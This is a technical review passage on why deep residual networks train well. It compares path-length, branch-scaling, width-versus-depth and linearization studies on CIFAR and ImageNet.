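All five 100-layer networks have the same number of paths, with the same lengths, yet one did not train and another did much worse than the rest. The difference lies in how much each path carries. The coin model for uncorrelated paths shows this for the untrained network, leaving aside downsampling blocks. With α in place of β, paths of length k supply a share of the squared gradient proportional to

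C(d, k) α²ᵏ

With α = 1, most of the gradient comes from paths through about half of the blocks, and its total squared size doubles with every block. Dividing each block's output by √2 stops this growth but leaves each path's share of the gradient unchanged, because it shrinks all paths by the same factor. With α = 1/√d, the gradient comes from paths that average about one block in length, whatever the depth, and paths of up to three blocks supply about 98% of the squared gradient. With α = 0, the gradient at first reaches the input only through the path that skips every branch, and the branches begin to contribute as training changes the multipliers.

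In the network with outputs divided by √2, signals neither explode nor vanish. It trained at 100 layers, but only with a learning rate one sixteenth of the one that worked best for α = 1/√d, and it failed at 1,000 layers. De and Smith concluded that a stable forward signal is not enough for training, and that the branches must also be small compared with the skip connections.

This supports a more careful version of the path view, in which short paths have to dominate the gradient early in training. De and Smith point out that the 2016 paper observed this dominance but did not identify its cause. They trace it to batch normalization. They also tried normalized networks whose branches do not start out relatively small, for example with normalization on the skip connections, and could not train them at large depths.

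The evidence cannot distinguish the short-path explanation from the small-update explanation, because making the branches smaller both makes short paths dominate and makes the updates small. It does count against any argument that relies only on the number of paths.

On ImageNet, batch normalization does more than keep the residual branches small. A 50-layer network with SkipInit reached 74.9% accuracy with batches of 256 images, about the same as the 75.0% with batch normalization. With batches of 4,096 images, SkipInit reached only 70.8%, while batch normalization still reached 74.9%.

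### How small the branches should be

Dherin and Munn tested whether the smallest branches work best, as one might expect if short paths are what make training possible. They multiplied every branch by a fixed λ, set to 1/n or 1/√n in networks of n blocks. The table gives their test accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Network | 10 blocks | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization, λ = 1 | 90.0% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
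| No normalization, λ = 1 | 85.2% | – | – |
| No normalization, λ = 1/n | 87.9% | 87.5% | 81.5% |
| No normalization, λ = 1/√n | 88.0% | 89.0% | 86.8% |

The networks of 1,000 blocks had half as many channels because of limited memory, so part of the drop in the last column may come from their smaller width. Results within each column can still be compared fairly. Both multipliers made deep networks trainable, but at 1,000 blocks the larger one was more than five points better.

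Dherin and Munn derived the factor λ = 1/n from the growing number of terms in their expansion theorem. Multiplying the terms of order k by λᵏ = 1/nᵏ turns each rapidly growing sum into something like an average. They suggest that this scaling suppresses the higher-order terms too much.

The count treats all terms of the same order as if they pointed in the same direction. If the terms are uncorrelated, their sum grows only as the square root of their number, and λ = 1/√n is enough to keep it constant as n grows. With λ = 1/n and 1,000 blocks, all the first-order terms together would then be only about 3% as large as the output of one unscaled branch, so the branches would contribute almost nothing at the start of training.

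In a further experiment with 16 blocks, Dherin and Munn varied λ from 0 upwards. At λ = 0, which leaves only the path that skips every branch, the network could not fit even its training images. Test accuracy rose with λ up to 1/√n, and every larger value made training diverge. They used only one learning rate, so a lower rate might have allowed a larger λ. Training seems to need short paths to dominate at first, but a network that relies on them too heavily loses accuracy.

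### Wider networks with fewer blocks

If gradients do not get through more than about 17 blocks, any further blocks may waste computation. Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016) built networks on this idea in *Wider or Deeper*. They rejected part of the theory behind it, arguing, as two of the NIPS reviewers had, that the number of subnetworks grows only linearly with depth.

Wu and colleagues argued for shallower networks because the blocks in a very deep one may not all learn together. In a network of two blocks, the first block receives one gradient directly through the second block's skip connection and another through its branch. If the gradient through the branch vanishes, the first block doesn't learn to produce output useful to the second block's branch, and serves only as a fixed preprocessing step for it. Wu and colleagues called a network with many such blocks "over-deepened" and proposed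 using the memory for wider layers instead.

Their best network had 17 blocks and 38 layers. Its top-1 error on ImageNet was 19.2%, compared with 20.7% for a 200-layer residual network. However, it was slower than a 152-layer residual network, processing 15.7 images a second compared with 41.8. A smaller network with eight blocks and 20 layers ran at about the same speed as the 152-layer network and had a slightly lower error of 21.0%.

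These results show that a good ImageNet classifier does not need 200 layers, but they are weak evidence for the path view. The new networks were much wider, with up to 4,096 channels, and Wu and colleagues said the networks probably succeeded because of their large capacity. The figure of 17 blocks came from a narrow network trained on CIFAR-10, and there is no reason to expect the same limit in a wide one trained on ImageNet.

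Wu and colleagues also repeated the 2016 gradient measurement on a 110-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and on 101-layer and 152-layer residual networks for ImageNet. In all three, gradients were much smaller through long paths than through short ones, so the original finding holds for more than one network and dataset. In their own 17-block network, gradients varied less with path length.

They favoured deeper networks over the shallowest possible ones, as long as all the blocks can learn together, because of their results on labelling every pixel of an image. When they reused the 20-layer network for this task, it scored 73.4 on a standard measure of overlap with the correct labels, below the 75.4 of a 101-layer residual network that it had beaten at classification. The 38-layer network scored 78.8.

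### More branches in each block

*Multi-Residual Networks* tried to increase the number of paths without adding depth. Each block has k branches side by side, all with the same input, and adds up their outputs:

y = x + f¹(x) + f²(x) + … + fᵏ(x)

A 14-layer network with ten branches per block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10. Kaiming He and colleagues' 110-layer networks, with the same number of weights, had errors of 6.37% and 6.61%. The paper presents this comparison as evidence that residual networks behave like ensembles.

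A network of n blocks, each with k parallel branches, has (k + 1)ⁿ paths, because a path can take one branch in each block or skip them all. The paper instead gives 2ᵏⁿ, treating each branch as one that can be used or skipped independently, but parallel branches cannot feed one another, so no path can use two in the same block. The 14-layer network has six blocks of ten branches and therefore 11⁶ paths, about 1.8 million. The 110-layer network has 1.8 × 10¹⁶, ten billion times as many, yet the two networks have nearly the same error.

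The paper also compares three pairs of networks, each with about the same number of weights. The path counts in this table use the corrected formula, and the errors are medians over five runs on CIFAR-10.

| Layers | Blocks | Branches per block | Paths | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11 | 1 | 2,048 | 7.75% |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 125 | 9.28% |
| 68 | 33 | 1 | 8.6 billion | 6.27% |
| 20 | 9 | 4 | 2.0 million | 6.31% |
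| 110 | 54 | 1 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 6.02% |
| 30 | 14 | 4 | 6.1 billion | 5.89% |

Cutting the depth from 24 layers to 8 clearly harmed performance, but cutting it from 110 to 30 did not. The paper attributes this to extra branches helping more than extra depth once a network has about 20 layers. The pattern was the same on ImageNet. An 18-layer network with two branches per block had a higher error than an ordinary 34-layer network (27.39% against 26.73%), while a 101-layer network with two branches per block had a slightly lower error than an ordinary 200-layer network (21.53% against 21.66%). Depth evidently has diminishing returns, and the number of paths does not explain the depth at which they begin.

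*Multi-Residual Networks* notes that two other designs with more branches in each block, ResNeXt and PolyNet, came second and third in the 2016 ImageNet classification contest. Wide residual networks, which simply have more channels, had already outperformed thousand-layer networks on CIFAR-10.

The practical lesson that extreme depth is rarely worthwhile did not depend on the ensemble view, and later work treats the two separately. Dherin and Munn describe wide residual networks as evidence in a continuing debate over width and depth. They contrast this evidence with theoretical results showing that the complexity of the functions a network can represent grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. They propose thinking of depth as the size of the ensemble and width as the capacity of its members.

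### Deep networks without short paths

The path view also implies that if short paths matter only because they carry gradient, a plain network should perform as well as a residual one once some other method keeps its gradients from becoming too small or too large.

Deep networks with no short paths at all are hard to find. Wu and colleagues cite Inception-v4, a 76-layer network that has no skip connections and trains well. Its layers split into parallel routes of different lengths, and the shortest route from input to output has only about 20 layers.

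Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, started from evidence that residual networks behave more like ensembles of shallow networks than like truly deep ones. They set out to train truly deep plain networks, without skip connections or normalization. An earlier method did this by reshaping the nonlinear functions before training, but it did not work well with ReLUs, and its networks overfitted on ImageNet much more than residual ones. Zhang and colleagues developed a version for ReLU-type functions. Their plain networks did not lose accuracy as depth increased, and Zhang and colleagues describe the ImageNet results as competitive with those of residual networks of the same width and depth.

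Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand (2025), in *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think*, point out that the plain networks, though competitive, still trailed by over one percentage point at 101 layers, even with K-FAC, a compute-intensive optimizer that takes the curvature of the loss into account. They also reviewed other attempts to make deep plain networks trainable, including one that reached 10,000 layers by keeping the network almost linear, and found none that fully closed the gap.

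The remaining gap has at least two possible explanations. Plain networks may still be harder to train in some way nobody has fixed, or residual networks may be better suited to images even when both kinds train equally well. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand argue that comparing networks trained from scratch cannot settle this, because K-FAC might itself cause numerical problems in plain networks. The reshaped functions also differ between the two kinds of network, so networks with the same number of layers are not equally nonlinear.

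### The functions a plain layer cannot compute

Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand first proved that a residual network is more than a plain network written another way. A plain layer computes ReLU(Wx + b), and a residual block of the same width computes x + ReLU(Wx + b). Setting W and b to zero makes the block return its input unchanged. No choice of W and b makes the plain layer do this for every input, because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and so gives some different inputs the same output.

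A plain layer can imitate the block if it has twice the width and a linear layer after it. Half of its units compute the branch, and the other half carry x. To get x through the ReLU unharmed, the layer adds a constant c large enough to make every value positive and subtracts it afterwards:

ReLU(x + c) − c = x

This works as long as no value of x falls below −c. The two kinds of network can therefore compute the same functions, but not with the same width and depth. The proof does not show which set of functions suits images better, so they tested that experimentally.

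### Linearizing a trained network

Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand took a fully trained plain network and removed part of its nonlinearity in two ways, one of which produces paths of mixed lengths. Both versions start from the same good solution, so differences in how easily they train should matter much less.

The network was RepVGG-A2, which has 23 layers and an accuracy of 76.4% on ImageNet, similar to that of a 50-layer residual network. It has skip connections around linear layers but none around a nonlinear function. They replaced each ReLU with a function that leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a learned slope α. With α = 0 this is an ordinary ReLU, and with α = 1 it is linear. They then continued training with an added penalty

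ω · Σ |1 − α_i|^0.5

which rewards the network for making its units linear. A larger ω removes more of the nonlinearity. Once a slope came within 0.01 of 1, they fixed it there.

In the channel-wise version, every channel had its own slope, so some channels of a layer could become linear while others stayed nonlinear. A path through a linear channel skips that layer's nonlinearity, much as a path in a residual network skips a branch. In the layer-wise version, all channels of a layer shared one slope, so the whole layer either became linear or stayed nonlinear, and every path had the same length.

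One experiment compared networks with the same average path length, counted in nonlinear units. In a network with 20 nonlinear layers, making half the channels in each layer linear gives an average length of 10, with some paths much shorter and some much longer. Making ten whole layers linear also gives an average of 10, but every path has exactly that length.

On ImageNet, the two versions performed about equally well until the average length fell below 12. Below that, the layer-wise networks were less accurate, and the gap widened as the networks became shallower. On CIFAR-10, the gap appeared only when the average length fell to about 4. The suggested explanation is that fixed path lengths become a handicap at greater average lengths when the dataset is harder. The experiment was repeated five times on CIFAR-100, with 60 rounds of further training instead of the ten used on ImageNet, and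 again showed a clear gap at short lengths.

The channel-wise networks developed a mixture of short and long paths, distributed much like those of ordinary residual networks. The penalty did not require this, since it would also have allowed them to make whole layers linear.

### Other explanations for the gap

The channel-wise networks had 7,786 more learned parameters than the layer-wise ones, out of about 26 million. To check whether these mattered, Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand gave the finished layer-wise networks separate slopes for each channel in the layers that were still nonlinear, and trained them further. This improved accuracy only very slightly, and adding a separate multiplier for each channel from the beginning did not noticeably reduce the gap either. The gap also remained when they compared networks by average slope or share of linear units instead of path length.

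A more serious concern is that the channel-wise method can make the least useful units linear wherever they are, while the layer-wise method must make all the units in a layer linear together, useful or not. Every layer-wise solution is also available to the channel-wise method, so we would expect the channel-wise networks to do at least as well even if mixed path lengths had no value.

A control experiment partly addresses whether greater freedom of choice is the only advantage of channel-wise linearization. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand linearized two 56-layer networks trained on CIFAR-100, one with skip connections and one without. The layer-wise version was only slightly worse than the channel-wise one in the residual network at average path lengths above 4, but the gap was much larger in the plain network. If greater freedom of choice were the only advantage, it should have appeared in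 both. Skip connections keep the path lengths mixed even when whole layers become linear, which would explain the small gap in the residual network.

The small-update explanation could also account for the control. Making a whole layer linear in a plain network changes everything the next layer receives, but in a residual network it changes only what one branch adds to the running total. The residual network should therefore tolerate the change better whether or not path lengths matter. Making randomly chosen channels linear would be a useful test, because it would keep the mixture of path lengths but remove the freedom to pick the least useful units.

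Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand conclude that networks with mixed path lengths do better on natural data for reasons beyond being easier to train. They present the experiment as one more indication of this rather than proof, partly because networks trained from scratch might behave differently. If they are right, the 2016 explanation is incomplete. Short paths would help a residual network learn, and a mix of short and long paths would also help it generalize.

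### Averaging over all paths

*The Effective Depth Paradox* compares networks trained from scratch. Fischer and Pitts used the plain average of path lengths to explain why residual networks keep improving with depth while VGG networks level off. Their 34-layer residual network has an average path length of 18 layers, close to the 19 of the deepest VGG network, but its accuracy is higher, at 73.2% against 71.8%. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand found a similar gap between mixed and fixed path lengths, but the residual and VGG networks differ in many other ways, such as the VGG network having more than six times as many weights.

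Fischer and Pitts also checked whether it matters that their average treats all paths equally. They weighted each path by the size of the gradient it carried late in training. This shortened the average path by 16–17% in the three residual networks, from 10.0 to 8.3 layers, from 18.0 to 15.1 and from 26.0 to 21.8. In the coin model, this means each branch reduces the gradient to about two thirds of its size. For the 54-block network of 2016, a reduction to about a quarter fitted the measurements, and weighting by gradient shortened the average path by about 60%.

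The three networks have only eight or 16 blocks, so their branches are probably larger relative to the running total. Equal weighting may be a tolerable approximation for them, but it would greatly overstate the typical path length in the deep network that Veit and his co-authors studied.

The study's accuracies are hard to explain. Its best network, ResNet-50, reached 76.1% on CIFAR-10, where the much smaller ResNet-32 in *BlockDrop* had reached 92.3%. De and Smith's 50-layer network came close to the study's 76.1% on ImageNet, a far harder dataset, with 75.0%. Either the training worked unusually badly or the reporting contains an error, so the study is a poor basis for deciding which kind of network makes better use of depth.
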